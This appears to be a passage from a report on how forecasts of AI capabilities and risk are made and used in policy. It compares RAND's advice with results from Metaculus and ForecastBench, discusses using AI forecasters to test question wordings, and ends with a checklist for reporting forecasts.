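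Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety and security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would do much more harm than building a testing laboratory too early. They also give three objections: money spent on a speculative danger is not available for present ones, badly designed rules favour large companies over startups, and an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending. Writing down the numbers answers the last objection. Preparation that costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* is worth paying for when the probability that it will be needed is above *C*/*L*. For example, a $2 billion laboratory that would prevent a $40 billion loss is worth building if that probability is above 5%.

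Other decisions can wait for evidence. A government can set a trigger in advance, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks, and review its plans when AI reaches it. The most useful forecasts then estimate how likely the trigger is by a given year and how much the risk would change if it occurred. Sarma and colleagues propose such triggers but warn against making the response automatic. AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. A trigger for a review is easier to defend than one for a ban, especially since forecasters don't always stick to their own conditional forecasts once the condition is met.

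Sarma and colleagues draw on these surveys for policy advice in a 2026 RAND report, written mainly for US policymakers. They treat the shift toward earlier dates as a strong signal but specific dates as weak evidence, and they advise agencies to plan for several scenarios instead of arguing about one year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published by the UK government, gives policymakers a measured trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Neither approach depends on a single pooled probability. According to Sarma and colleagues, decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a probability alone doesn't show whether a particular policy would change it.

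In 2024 wargames on AGI, described in the RAND report, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The report itself uses the wrong definition of HLMI when it discusses the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL. It describes HLMI as AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person, which is the much easier definition from Müller and Bostrom's survey. The report gives the right definition elsewhere, but a reader who saw only that passage would think the gap was between a modest milestone and a demanding one.

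### AI forecasters as a way to test questions

Testing every important wording on human experts would be slow and expensive, since a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). AI forecasters can answer many versions of the same question cheaply, and they are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on standard questions.

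The Metaculus tournaments are good evidence of this because professionals and bots forecast the same events at the same time. Metaculus reports that the bot team's score against the professionals rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026, and Wilson's results for that summer put it at −0.26. Neither 2026 score is statistically distinguishable from zero. The best individual people still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer.

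The evidence from ForecastBench, a continuous test of AI forecasters, is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring improving AI systems against this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, but the institute also lists this limitation.

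Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the forecasters tested by August 2026, including the superforecaster median, reliably beat that price. Good scores on these questions may therefore reflect little more than staying close to the market. Forecasters have no market price they could sensibly copy when estimating the chance of a one-in-a-million catastrophe in 2100.

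AI forecasters could be very useful for finding questions whose forecasts depend heavily on how they are asked. Suppose an organiser wants to test two answer formats, each with and without examples of rare events, for three definitions of catastrophe and four deadlines. With 15 people for each of the 48 versions, the study would need 720 experts, about twice as many as LEAP has on its panel. The organiser could instead put all 48 versions to several AI systems in an afternoon, using a fresh copy for each version so that no copy has seen the others, and then test the few most suspicious differences on people.

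The results would show how a question affects AI systems' answers, but people may respond differently. A model's training data may also include the published surveys, so it might repeat their 5% regardless of the wording. Answers from one model aren't independent, so a small spread among a hundred of them wouldn't mean that the forecast is reliable.

Using AI systems to make the forecasts themselves would be much harder to justify. The 2026 Metaculus questions resolved within months. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind top superforecasters. Policymakers also usually want to know what a policy would *cause*, which a conditional forecast alone doesn't show.

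The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to observe its effect directly, which they can't do with real history. But skill in a game with fixed rules may not carry over to AI policy.

These systems have also forecast AI progress badly. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September. Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time", which may be one reason for the poor forecasts. This advice is sensible for a question about next quarter's car sales, but applying it to the long-run effects of AI means assuming the sceptics' position from the start.

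### A checklist for reporting forecasts

A report that uses forecasts of AI capabilities or risk should do the following:

- Print the whole question, including the answer format, the deadline, any conditions, and any examples or earlier forecasts that respondents saw.
- State who answered, how the organisers chose them and how many people declined.
- Give the result for each group and each wording before any pooled number.
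- Show the middle half of individual answers and the number of people who answered 0%, and keep this separate from the confidence interval for the average.
- Name the pooling rule, and give the result under at least one other rule if it would change the decision.
- For dates, give the years for a low and a high probability, such as 20% and 80%, as well as the 50% date.
- For a conditional forecast, give the probability of the condition too.
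- Describe the forecasters' record on resolved questions, and how closely those questions resemble this one.
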